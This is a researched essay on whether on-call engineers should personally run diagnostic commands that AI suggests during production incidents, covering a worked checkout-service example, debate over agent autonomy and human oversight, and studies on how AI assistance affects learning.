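# Should humans run the diagnostic commands that AI suggests? Human execution and oversight in production operations

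## Production incidents and the dispute over who should run the commands

Production is the set of live computer systems that serve a company's users, as opposed to the copies on which its engineers test changes. An incident is an event in which something in production fails or slows down and someone has to respond. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automating incident response, defines an incident more precisely as a period in which a service misses, or credibly threatens to miss, a target its operators have chosen. For an online shop, the target might be that 99.9% of purchases go through.

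Incidents happen at any hour, so companies keep a rotation of on-call engineers. The engineer on duty receives the alert, often as a phone notification called a page, and must respond. Much of this work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping production systems working, which began at Google more than two decades ago. On-call engineers can rarely see a fault directly, so they rely on telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. Telemetry consists mainly of metrics (numbers over time, such as errors per second), logs (lines of text that programs write as they work) and traces (records of one request's path through many services).

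The engineer runs diagnostic commands to query that data or inspect a machine directly. These commands are meant to show what a system is doing without changing it, whereas a mitigation changes production to stop the harm. Mitigations include restarting a program and performing a rollback, which restores the previous version of the software.

A language model can help with diagnosis in two ways. It can act as an adviser, proposing a command that the engineer runs in a terminal before pasting the output back into the chat. Or it can work as an AI agent, with surrounding software that lists the tools it can use, such as a log search. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request with whatever credentials the company has granted and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a diagnosis or stops without one. Zhao and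 colleagues call the adviser a copilot and reserve "agent" for systems that pursue a goal through repeated observation and tool use.

Under a human-execution requirement, AI may suggest diagnostic commands, but a person must run them. This is stricter than requiring approval, where a person consents to a command and the agent then runs it. Supporters expect the requirement to teach engineers, keep their skills fresh, catch the AI's mistakes and make clear who is responsible. Opponents think it wastes time while users suffer, and doubt that it does much to achieve these goals.

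### An incident at a checkout service

A hypothetical online shop has a checkout service, which turns a customer's basket into an order. Six identical copies run on Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and replaces programs across many machines. Checkout calls a separate payments service and writes each order to a database. An alert wakes the on-call engineer at 3:00 a.m. because one purchase in five is failing with an error.

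The alert is only a symptom, and the cause may be one of several changes made tonight. At 1:50 a.m. an automated process released version 2.41 of checkout, which adds discount codes. At 2:15 the payments service received new network settings. At 2:30 a sales-reporting job ran against the orders database for the first time. The release may have a bug, the new settings may be stopping checkout from reaching payments, or the reporting job may be leaving too little database capacity for everything else.

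Real incidents usually branch even further. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, writes that one dip in availability might be a capacity problem, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and that the evidence for each is in a different place and needs a different query language. Much of the skill is in choosing the first few questions to ask, because each answer determines the next query.

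For the checkout incident, six commands would cover most of the ground:

| Diagnostic command | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods -n shop -l app=checkout` | Whether all six copies are running, and whether any has crashed and restarted |
| `helm history checkout -n shop` | When each release of checkout went out, and which version it was |
| `sum(rate(http_requests_total{app="checkout",code="500"}[5m]))` | Errors per second, from the metrics database; a graph of the last few hours shows when the trouble began |
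| `kubectl logs deployment/checkout -n shop --since=15m` | What one of the six copies has written to its log in the last 15 minutes |
| `curl -w '%{http_code} %{time_total}' payments/health` | Whether the payments service answers, and how fast |
| `psql -h orders-db -c "SELECT application_name, state, count(*) FROM pg_stat_activity GROUP BY 1, 2"` | How many database connections each program holds, and whether it is using them |

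Suppose the engineer runs them in that order. All six copies are up and none has restarted, so checkout is not crashing. The release history confirms the 1:50 deployment. The graph shows the first errors at 2:45, fifteen minutes after the reporting job started and almost an hour after the release, which suggests the job is the cause. The log is full of timeouts from waiting for a database connection. Those are also consistent with the reporting job, though they don't rule out the release. Payments responds normally in 40 milliseconds, so the engineer can rule it out.

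The last query changes the diagnosis. It shows that the reporting job holds three connections, while checkout holds all 90 that its settings allow. Of those 90, 84 are "idle in transaction", meaning that the program began work in the database and never finished it. The new release is leaking connections, and the supply took most of an hour to run low.

Now the engineer has to pick a mitigation. Restarting checkout would free the connections and stop the errors for about an hour, but rolling back to version 2.40 would remove the cause. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release rather than the shortage of connections. The engineer rolls back, then watches the error rate until it is within its target again. A day or two later the team reviews the record of the incident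 and finds that version 2.41 never closes the transaction when a customer enters an invalid discount code. The team also adds an alert for connections running low.

### The exchange of July 2025

In the July 2025 essay *Stop Building AI Tools Backwards*, software engineer Hazel Weakly argued for leaving such an investigation to people. In Weakly's view, people learn by doing the work themselves and by copying and improving on what others in their group have done. A tool that goes straight to the answer removes the work that makes both kinds of learning possible. Weakly therefore wants AI to prompt and guide the responder during an incident, much as an experienced colleague would teach someone early in their career, and not to investigate on the responder's behalf. This is meant to help the team as well as the individual, since what one person works out can become part of the group's knowledge.

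On July 23 the essay reached Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where the thread *Building better AI tools* (2025) drew 154 comments. Thomas Ptacek, a software developer and security researcher, wrote the top comment. He thought the argument would make sense for coding assistants but made little sense for incidents. "The purpose of incident resolution is to resolve incidents," he wrote. He saw no value in having people comb through logs to isolate anomalies and form hypotheses, and considered AI tools fundamentally better at this work, for the same reason that computers are better at chess.

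Ptacek mainly objected to where Weakly had drawn the line. He read the essay as separating advice from action of any kind. He would not let an agent run a Terraform apply, for example, a command that creates, alters or deletes a company's cloud infrastructure to match a written description. But he thought plenty of other actions were safe to hand over, such as dumping a machine's network routing configuration or inspecting the current state of DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. An agent has to act to carry out these steps, but none of them could plausibly destroy anything. According to another comment, if a search cluster has run out of disk space, an agent should point out which old data is filling the disk and how to delete it, but leave the deletion to a person.

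The two positions are closer than the tone of the thread suggests. When a commenter objected that people must stay in the loop to take responsibility and make sure the right actions happen, Ptacek answered, "Nobody disputes this." Weakly's design also keeps people in the loop, because the responder investigates and decides. Both put some actions off limits to agents, but Weakly sets the limits by who is investigating, while Ptacek sets them by what the action could damage.

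The six commands in the table fall between those two tests. A tool built on Weakly's principle might ask the engineer whether anything could be using up the database connections, and leave them to write the query. The kind of agent Ptacek had in mind would run all six commands at once and have several hypotheses, with evidence for each, by the time the engineer had opened a laptop.

Other commenters defended Weakly. One argued that handing over the whole job breaks how responders learn, though Ptacek thought people would learn more from seeing the results of many investigative steps side by side. Another worried that an agent would fixate on the wrong thing and that people would then decide the logs held nothing else of interest. The checkout incident shows how this could happen. An agent that stopped after the error graph and the log would have blamed the reporting job, and a tired engineer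 might well have believed it.

Ptacek also did not yet work the way he proposed. When he used a language model to debug storage volumes, he still ran the commands himself and copied the text back and forth by hand. He disliked doing this, but said nobody had solved the security problems of letting an agent do it.

A year later, some specialists in incident response opposed letting AI make changes to production. In an interview published in Salter's (2026) *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that studies how teams handle incidents, favored giving AI read-only access during incidents, so that an agent could query a system but not alter it. Long argued that write access strong enough to be useful is probably also dangerous, and that incidents are confusing enough without a strange decision to undo. This is close to Ptacek's position,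 though Long reached it more out of caution than impatience. There was also still concern that AI could misdirect an investigation. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rated the company's model Claude as superhuman at observing logs and traces but still prone to confusing correlation with causation.

### How common investigating agents are in late 2026

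In the Hacker News thread, Weakly had praised Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that works from a written specification, as very close to the idea in the essay. By August 2026 the Kiro team was using an agent to investigate its own production alerts. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, describes an alarm that fired at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday. Within 14 minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis, with each claim linked to the query behind it. The on-call engineer's job was to read the diagnosis and decide what to do. The agent has read-only credentials for the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data.

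Google has gone further. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a read-only system that intercepts alerts before they reach a person and spends about two minutes gathering evidence from monitoring data, logs and records of recent changes. A separate agent, AI Operator, has run on thousands of incidents. It investigates and selects a mitigation. A person must accept the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent carries it out by itself in minor incidents.

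Companies can buy agents instead of building them, and the choice grew quickly toward the end of the year. In early November, Honeycomb (2026), which sells tools for examining telemetry, launched SRE agents that act only within set limits. Later that month, ResolveAI announced an agent that responds to alerts itself, resolves the incidents it can, and calls an engineer only when needed. AWS then made its Ops Agent, the successor to an earlier DevOps Agent, generally available, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Zacks' *Datadog Q3 Earnings & Revenues Surpass Estimates, Both Rise Y/Y* (2026) reported that about a third of the monitoring company's roughly 33,500 customers use at least one AI product, though not all of those products investigate incidents.

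Survey estimates of AI adoption in operations range from under a fifth to about three quarters, largely because the questions and respondents differ. In LogicMonitor's SRE Report 2026, 18% of respondents said their organization had already implemented agents based on language models, for any purpose, and another 38% said theirs planned to within twelve months. SecurityBrief Asia reported research by the monitoring company Dynatrace in which half of the SRE respondents used AI-powered tools for automated incident response, a category that also includes tools much simpler than agents. NeuBird AI (2026), a vendor in this market, surveyed 1,039 operations professionals in February 2026 about missed and ignored alerts. Among executives, 74% said their organization was actively using AI on such problems, compared with 39% of engineers. The engineers' figure is probably the better guide to on-call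 practice. Carrier Management (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same survey, listed automated root cause analysis as the leading use among organizations that had deployed AI in incident management.

More people see value in AI help than use it. In a 2026 survey by Grafana Labs, another monitoring company, about nine in ten respondents saw value in AI help with root cause analysis, and 77% saw value in AI that takes action on its own. Another 15% did not yet trust AI to act on its own.

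Published research is more cautious than the market. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 language-model systems from literature up to August 2026. They found 14 copilots, six read-only investigators and only two systems that could change anything. They classified each system by what its evaluation had tested, so some of the copilots may be able to do more than advise.

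## Choosing, running, approving and interpreting a command

Weakly and Ptacek both wanted to keep people in the loop but disagreed about most of what an agent should do during an incident. This was possible because "in the loop" covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists some of them: a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the work as it happens, step in partway through or inspect the result. These jobs differ in what information the person sees and how much time and effort they take.

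Lawmakers face the same problem. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty US government policies require a person to oversee or take part in decisions made with algorithms, but that a person can be in the loop without being effective. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash, leaving a driver who was formally in charge but could do nothing to prevent it. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to specify what the person is there to do. For diagnostic commands, that means looking separately at choosing, running, approving and interpreting them.

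### The acts in a single diagnostic step

The last query in the checkout incident exposed the leaking database connections. Getting from the puzzle to the rollback took six acts:

- Choosing the question means deciding which fact about the system would best separate the remaining explanations. Here the question was which program held the database connections.
- Composing the command means turning that question into exact text, with the right tool, target, filters and time range. The engineer had to know that the database lists its connections in a view called `pg_stat_activity`, and had to group them by state as well as by program.
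- Approving means consenting to a specific command before it runs, with the power to refuse.
- Running means making the command execute against production, under somebody's credentials.
- Reading the output means working out what the result implies for each explanation. Here the unfinished transactions pointed to the new release and away from the reporting job.
- Deciding what to do next means asking another question, changing production, calling a colleague or stopping.

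An engineer working alone may do all six acts in a minute without noticing that they are separate. Approval is hardly a separate step, because pressing Enter is a form of consent. This is probably why people tend to assume that whoever runs a command has also judged it worth running. That assumption no longer holds once an AI takes over some of the acts.

The acts aren't fully separable, though. In the Hacker News thread *Building better AI tools*, one commenter compared programming with building circuits, where the thinking went into deciding where the transistors should go and a machine that soldered them only let people test sooner. Another replied that writing code was often a big part of how they thought a problem through. The same is true of writing queries. An engineer who groups connections by state has already guessed that some might be stuck. Without that grouping, the result would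 have shown only that checkout held 90 connections and the reporting job three, which could also mean that checkout was busy.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if nothing proceeds without them, and on the loop if the process runs by itself while they watch and can stop it. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) treats this as a difference in kind. According to the summary of their account in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), there is no output without the contribution of the person in the loop, while the person on the loop is outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override what it produces.

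According to Baum and Laux, oversight in the ethically and legally relevant sense happens on the loop. This complicates the case for requiring human execution, because making a person run each command ensures that the investigation can't proceed without them, but not that they are supervising it.

Writers use these terms differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in the loop", including some people others would describe as "on the loop". They call a process with no human involvement or oversight "off the loop".

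Being on the loop also requires enough time to intervene. Google's AI Operator displays its reasoning as it works, and the on-call engineer can comment on any step or redirect the agent. But an agent that launches six short queries together may finish before anyone has read the first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the related point that if an opaque agent takes an irreversible action before it asks, the person has been notified but has no control. Missing the chance to intervene matters much more for a deletion than for a log search.

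The same person can be in the loop for one action and on the loop for another. In *Shift-AI*, Aires describes how a team at Mercedes-Benz.io, a software company owned by the carmaker, uses agents in incident response. Aires recommends explicit approval for high-impact or irreversible actions and supervision for lower-risk, reversible steps. The choice should depend on the action's scope and reversibility, not on how polished the agent looks in a demonstration.

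### The checkout incident under five arrangements

Suppose the same alert arrives at 3:00 a.m. under five different arrangements. In the first, the engineer works unaided and does every step, so any mistake is the engineer's own. The error graph makes the reporting job look responsible, and the engineer has to doubt this enough to check what is holding the connections.

In the second, critique, the engineer still investigates, and an AI reviews the work. After five commands the engineer writes in the incident channel that the reporting job has used up the database's capacity. The AI replies that nothing so far shows which program holds the connections, and that version 2.41 is still a possible cause. The engineer then has to work out how to check.

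In *AI: Where in the Loop Should Humans Go?* (2025), an essay on the blog My bad opinions, reliability engineer Fred Hebert prefers tools that read a person's own incident summary and point out what they might have forgotten. Hebert objects to tools that write the summary, because people then stop trying to piece together what happened. Hebert suggests asking whether a tool helps people look, tells them where to look, forces them to look there, tells them what to do, or forces them to do it. The further along that list a tool is, the more its limits also limit the person using it.

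In the third arrangement, pasting, the engineer copies the alert into a chat. The AI suggests checking whether all six copies of checkout are running. The engineer runs the command and pastes back the result, and the AI suggests the next one. After six rounds, the AI reports that version 2.41 is leaking connections and recommends a rollback. The engineer has run every command, but never had to think of checking connections or know that `pg_stat_activity` exists. A careful engineer would read each result before pasting it, but the investigation would continue even if they didn't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an operator who only carries out a computer's instructions a "transducer", a device that converts one kind of signal into another.

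In the fourth, approval, the AI proposes the same six commands and the engineer clicks to allow each one. The agent then runs it and reads the output. The engineer will naturally consider whether a command is safe, but can approve it without judging whether it's the right one to run. Approving can also become a habit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the user's role, includes a level where the user is an approver, and lists how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals at that level as an open question.

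In the fifth, free querying, the alert starts the kind of agent Ptacek had in mind, limited to read-only access. The agent ranks the leaking release as the most likely cause and the reporting job second, with the connection counts as evidence. The engineer reads the report and decides whether to roll back. Aires describes a similar practice, in which the agent correlates recent changes with telemetry and past incidents, then gives people ranked hypotheses with confidence levels and evidence. The engineer may have been asleep during the queries, and so off the loop, but is in the loop for the mitigation.

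When an agent can query freely, the engineer has to notice which queries are missing. Aires describes an investigation in which the agent analyzed one service while the fault was in another, a recently added dependency of the first. Nobody had given the agent the information it needed to follow that connection, and its analysis was plausible but wrong. The checkout agent could make the same mistake if it had no access to the database, and the engineer would then have to spot the missing query.

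| Act | Unaided work | Critique | Pasting | Approval | Free querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Person | Person; AI points out gaps | AI | AI | AI |
| Compose the command | Person | Person | AI | AI | AI |
| Approve the command | Person | Person | Person | Person | No one, for individual commands |
| Run the command | Person | Person | Person | AI | AI |
| Read the output | Person | Person, then AI | AI; person if they choose | AI; person if they choose | AI; person reviews the report |
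| Decide what to do next | Person | Person | AI picks queries; person decides on mitigation | AI picks queries; person decides on mitigation | AI picks queries; person decides on mitigation |

Pasting a command and approving one differ in only one row, the one that a human-execution requirement controls. Running a command by hand also lets the engineer edit it first and see the raw output before the AI comments on it, though a well-designed approval screen could allow both. A pasted command runs with the engineer's own credentials, which may allow changes to production, while a company can restrict an agent to read-only access.

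The arrangements also differ in how independent the person's judgment is. Baum and Laux distinguish cases where the overseer and the system each form their own view from cases where the overseer's view partly consists of the system's output. Under critique, the engineer commits to an explanation before the AI comments, whereas under free querying the engineer usually starts from the agent's explanation. Pasting is closer to free querying in this respect, even though the engineer is much busier.

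### Two scales of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a way to grade these differences in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), using air traffic control as their main example. They divided work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the checkout incident, the four functions are fetching logs and connection counts, combining them into an explanation, choosing a rollback over a restart, and performing the rollback.

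Their scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and by level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. For a single diagnostic command, requiring a human to run it limits automation to level 4, and requiring human approval limits it to level 5. At level 6 the person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

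Grading the four functions separately shows that requiring a human to run the commands preserves little of the human's role in the thinking. When a person pastes in commands the AI suggests, the AI already does most of the analysis and recommends the decision, while the person does the manual work of acquiring the information. Letting the AI query freely automates that work too, but the analysis was already largely automated. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging any such change first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, among other things, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

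Google's scale is specific to production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, L0 to L4, according to which parts of an incident the AI handles:

| Level | Investigates | Approves a change | Carries it out | Handles novel incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | AI | Person | Person | Person |
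| L2, partial autonomy | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | AI | AI, in well-defined cases | AI, in well-defined cases | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Their table labels the approval column "Mitigate", but under their definitions, a person at L2 approves a plan before the system carries it out. This approval applies to changes in production. The AI already investigates at L1, where a person still approves every change and makes it by hand.

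The scale has no obvious place for pasting, where the AI directs the investigation and a person carries it out. The dispute over diagnostic commands is about handing investigation to the AI, which Google considers the least demanding step. Reaching L1 often takes little more than suitable tools and getting people to use them, whereas moving from L2 to L3 requires high precision and robust safety controls, because the system will change production without human approval.

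### What a rule about execution leaves open

A person can run every command in an investigation without deciding anything until the mitigation. Common definitions make this easy to miss. In Zhao and colleagues' definition of a copilot, a human "executes and judges" the advice, but a person who pastes commands can execute them without judging them. Zhao and colleagues treat a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties, which include keeping track of hypotheses and repeatedly selecting observations or tools. A chat that revises its hypotheses after each pasted result and then picks the next query arguably meets that standard, even if a person runs every query.

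The requirement guarantees that the investigation moves slowly enough for a person to object, and that the system's records show a human name beside each command. Crootof and colleagues include friction and accountability among nine roles a human in the loop might play. They also include correcting errors, which depends on whether the person reads and understands the command. Their list, which they don't claim is complete, doesn't include the person's own learning.

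Learning is central to Weakly's essay, which defends starting an investigation and recalling what to check more than it defends typing commands. It draws on retrieval practice, which means learning by making an effort to recall something instead of being shown it again. An engineer who pastes a command from the AI doesn't have to recall what to check. To protect what Weakly values, a rule would have to cover the choice of what to investigate, perhaps by having engineers name a suspected cause and a way to test it before the AI offers its own.

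Such a rule could let the agent run the query. Google's engineers can already use a command-line assistant to search logs and monitoring data in ordinary language. An engineer might ask it which programs hold connections to the orders database and whether those connections are in use. The engineer would choose the question, and the assistant would write and run the command. Requiring a human to run every command would forbid this, but would still allow the engineer to paste six commands without understanding any of them.

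## Whether people learn more by running the commands themselves

Weakly's essay begins with how people learn and spends most of its length applying this to incident response. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn by making an effort to recall something, more than by looking at it again.
2. What they learn best in this way is a process, such as how to narrow down the cause of an outage.
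3. An agent that investigates by itself removes the need to recall anything, so the responder gets an answer but little practice at finding one.
4. Tools should therefore support a process that people carry out themselves, in four steps: explain, demonstrate, guide and enhance.

In the checkout incident, a tool built this way might first explain that errors that begin long after a release may mean a resource is slowly running out. If the engineer didn't know how to check, the tool could demonstrate by listing the connections to a test database. It could then guide the engineer with questions as they checked the orders database themselves. Afterwards, it could enhance the team's process by saving the query where the next person on call would find it.

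On this view, it would be bad for the AI to start by telling the engineer that version 2.41 is leaking connections and offering a button to roll it back. By the same reasoning, giving the engineer a finished query to paste would be little better.

In the Hacker News thread, the commenter jpc0 read the essay as describing a tool that does almost nothing at first. It monitors what people do, and once they have searched for the same logs often enough, it offers a button that runs the search with some of the details filled in. jpc0 accepted that this would be much harder to build than an agent, but thought it would make people more efficient while preserving their ability to reason about the process.

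### Recalling and rereading

Psychologists have tested the first premise many times, usually with material that has little to do with outages. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then reread one passage and wrote down as much as they could remember of the other, without feedback. Students who took a final test five minutes later did slightly better on the passage they had reread, recalling 81% of it and 75% of the other. Those who took the test a week later did much better on the passage they had tried to recall, remembering 56% of it and 42% of the one they had reread.

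A second experiment gave 180 students a single passage and four periods to spend on it:

| How students spent the four periods | Average number of readings | How well they expected to remember it in a week (1–7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in all four | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Reading in three, recalling in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
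| Reading in one, recalling in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage were the most confident of remembering it and, a week later, remembered the least.

This supports Weakly's first premise, at least for memory. It also suggests why a team might not notice that it was learning less. The benefit of recall appeared only after a delay, and the students didn't predict it. An engineer who reads an agent's clear explanation may likewise feel that they understand the database, and find out months later that they remember little of it.

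But remembering facts about sea otters is very different from diagnosing a fault. These students could also recall about 70% of the passage on their first attempt, so they had plenty to practice on. An engineer who has never heard of `pg_stat_activity` can't recall it. Weakly's argument holds for that engineer only if struggling with an unfamiliar problem teaches more than seeing how somebody else solved it.

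### Studying somebody else's solution

The evidence mostly suggests that beginners learn less by doing the work themselves than by studying worked examples, which set out a problem together with each step of its solution. In a series of algebra experiments that Sweller and Cooper reported in 1985, students got through worked examples much faster than ordinary practice problems, and those who had studied the examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, they took roughly half the time and made roughly a fifth of the errors.

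Sweller and Cooper thought that skill in algebra depends on knowing many problem types, and that searching for a solution interferes with learning them. The benefit they found applied only to new problems with the same structure as the examples. An engineer who had studied a report on the checkout incident might recognize the next connection leak at once, but do no better than anyone else when a security certificate expired.

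Finding faults in electrical circuits is closer to incident work than algebra is. Van Gog, Kester and Paas (2011), in *Effects of worked examples, example-problem, and problem-example pairs on novices' learning*, taught fault-finding to secondary-school students who had never done it. Each student had four training tasks. Some students only studied worked examples, some only solved problems, and the rest alternated between the two, starting with either an example or a problem. Students who only studied examples did as well as those who alternated starting with an example, and both groups did better than students who only solved problems. Students who alternated starting with a problem did no better than those who only solved problems.

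That result counts against having new engineers attempt a diagnosis before they see one. Recall may also help less with this kind of learning than with learning from prose. In a 2012 follow-up, van Gog and Kester tested students again after a week, when practice at solving problems should have begun to help. The students who had only studied examples did better than those who had alternated between studying examples and solving problems.

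As learners gain experience, however, the advantage of guidance shrinks and can become a disadvantage. Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. An experienced person has to read through help that only a beginner needs and reconcile it with what they already know. Van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2008), in *Effects of studying sequences*, found a similar effect in circuit troubleshooting. Explaining the reasoning behind each step made training more efficient at first, but later the explanations became redundant and made training less efficient.

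Weakly's second premise therefore needs a qualification. Requiring humans to run the commands treats new and senior engineers alike, even though they may learn differently. A new engineer probably benefits from an explanation of why somebody decided to check the database connections, but a senior engineer may find that the same explanation gets in the way and learn more by working it out.

### What an agent's investigation could teach

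Ptacek's reply to Weakly in effect treats an agent's investigation as a good worked example, though he didn't use that term. In *Building better AI tools*, he wrote that responders usually follow one hypothesis for 20 or 30 minutes, then move on to the next, and never step back far enough to see the whole problem. An agent can pursue several hypotheses at once, and Ptacek thought that seeing the results together would be a powerful way for people to learn the techniques themselves.

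In his answer to jpc0, Ptacek added that any one operator has met only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whereas a model has learned from a vast number of diagnostic case studies and so takes useful steps that people probably wouldn't. For example, an engineer with a corrupted storage volume could paste the output of a few diagnostic tools into a chat, and within five to ten seconds the model would detect that the block sizes on different lines didn't match. Ptacek valued agents for giving a skilled operator a well-documented list of hypotheses to start from. He didn't claim that they solve incidents at the first attempt, or even that most of their hypotheses are good.

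Ptacek's argument is about a skilled operator, but in research on worked examples, skilled people tend to gain the least. The beginners who would gain the most may not be able to tell which of the agent's hypotheses are good. His argument works best for an engineer who is experienced in general but new to the part of the system that has failed, such as someone with ten years in networking who is a beginner with databases.

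How much people learn also depends on what the agent shows them. One commenter in the thread argued that a colleague who asks how to do something learns one thing from the answer alone, but also learns how to find the next answer if the reply includes the search. For people to learn this from an agent's report on the checkout incident, the report would need to include the commands the agent ran, what each one ruled out and why the agent stopped suspecting the reporting job. They would learn much less from a ranked list of causes.

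Other commenters doubted that even a complete record could teach the skill that matters. One suspected that this skill is coming up with hypotheses and rejecting them quickly, and wasn't sure anyone could practice it after an incident, once they knew how it ended. This commenter was happy for critical incidents to be solved as fast as possible, but saw room for a middle ground in less critical ones.

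A strong chess player discussed Ptacek's comparison between AI tools and chess computers. Chess programs analyze positions far more thoroughly than any person can, and professionals consult them all the time when they only need the best move. But the player couldn't imagine improving without analyzing positions by hand, and noted that even grandmasters drill basic tactics.

The checkout incident suggests the skeptics have a point. The leak looks obvious once you have read in a report that 84 connections were stuck in unfinished transactions. Without the report, an engineer would have to doubt that the reporting job was the cause, even though the error graph strongly suggested it was. Reading about this is easier than doing it, and is probably worse practice.

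### Programmers learning with AI

The most direct evidence comes from programming. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it as fast as they could. All had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

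According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and had to resolve them on their own. Some were typing mistakes that taught them little, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs its tasks, which the quiz tested.

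Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
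| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the behavior in the bottom row is a lot like pasting the assistant's commands during an incident. These four people kept giving the assistant problems to solve without trying to understand the solutions, and they were the slowest and lowest-scoring group. They may already have been struggling.

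Shen and Tamkin compared nine people who pasted the AI assistant's code into their files with nine who typed it out by hand. The typists took longer, but in this small sample their quiz scores were not notably different. Typing out code that an AI has written is much like running a command that an AI has chosen, because in both cases the person does only the last step by hand, after the thinking is done.

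People may understand even less when they work with an agent than when they use a chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines.

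The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. They had been able to accept or reject each edit and read a summary of the agent's work, but this wasn't enough to make them understand what they were approving. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted in prompts without much thought tended to understand the least.

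Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their page using only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for each student's performance on the original task, the agent's users did worse than the others.

The students who wrote their own code understood it better, but this may not support human execution, because their chatbot also withheld the finished answer. They had to decide what to write and where it belonged, whereas someone required to run a command can still get the exact command from the AI. The experiment also measured only how well students understood their own code, which Balepur and colleagues distinguish from learning a skill that carries over to other code.

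In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared programming with and without AI. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often either way, but said that with AI they spent less time stepping through code in a debugger, reading documentation and discussing problems with colleagues. They also said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when using AI.

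Self-reports can't show what anybody learned. But fixing the same number of bugs with less investigation is what we'd expect if Weakly's third premise is right, and fewer conversations with colleagues would also weaken the shared learning the essay describes.

### Answers, hints and feedback

AI doesn't always reduce learning. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed trials that tested how people performed without AI after they had practiced with it. The results ranged from clearly worse to clearly better. Fan explains this range by distinguishing the interface people receive from the thinking they do while using it. A person can click through a series of hints without thinking, or check a complete answer line by line. In the trials, later performance tended to depend on how much of the thinking people had done themselves. Fan treats this explanation as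 a strong possibility and not an established fact, because researchers can randomly assign an interface but not how much people think while using it.

In one of those trials, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without a tutor, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher on the practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

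Other trials found gains. Contractor and Reyes found that an assistant improved people's later unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts, and people who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practice empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. Kumar's setup resembles the critique arrangement, in which the engineer investigates and the AI comments.

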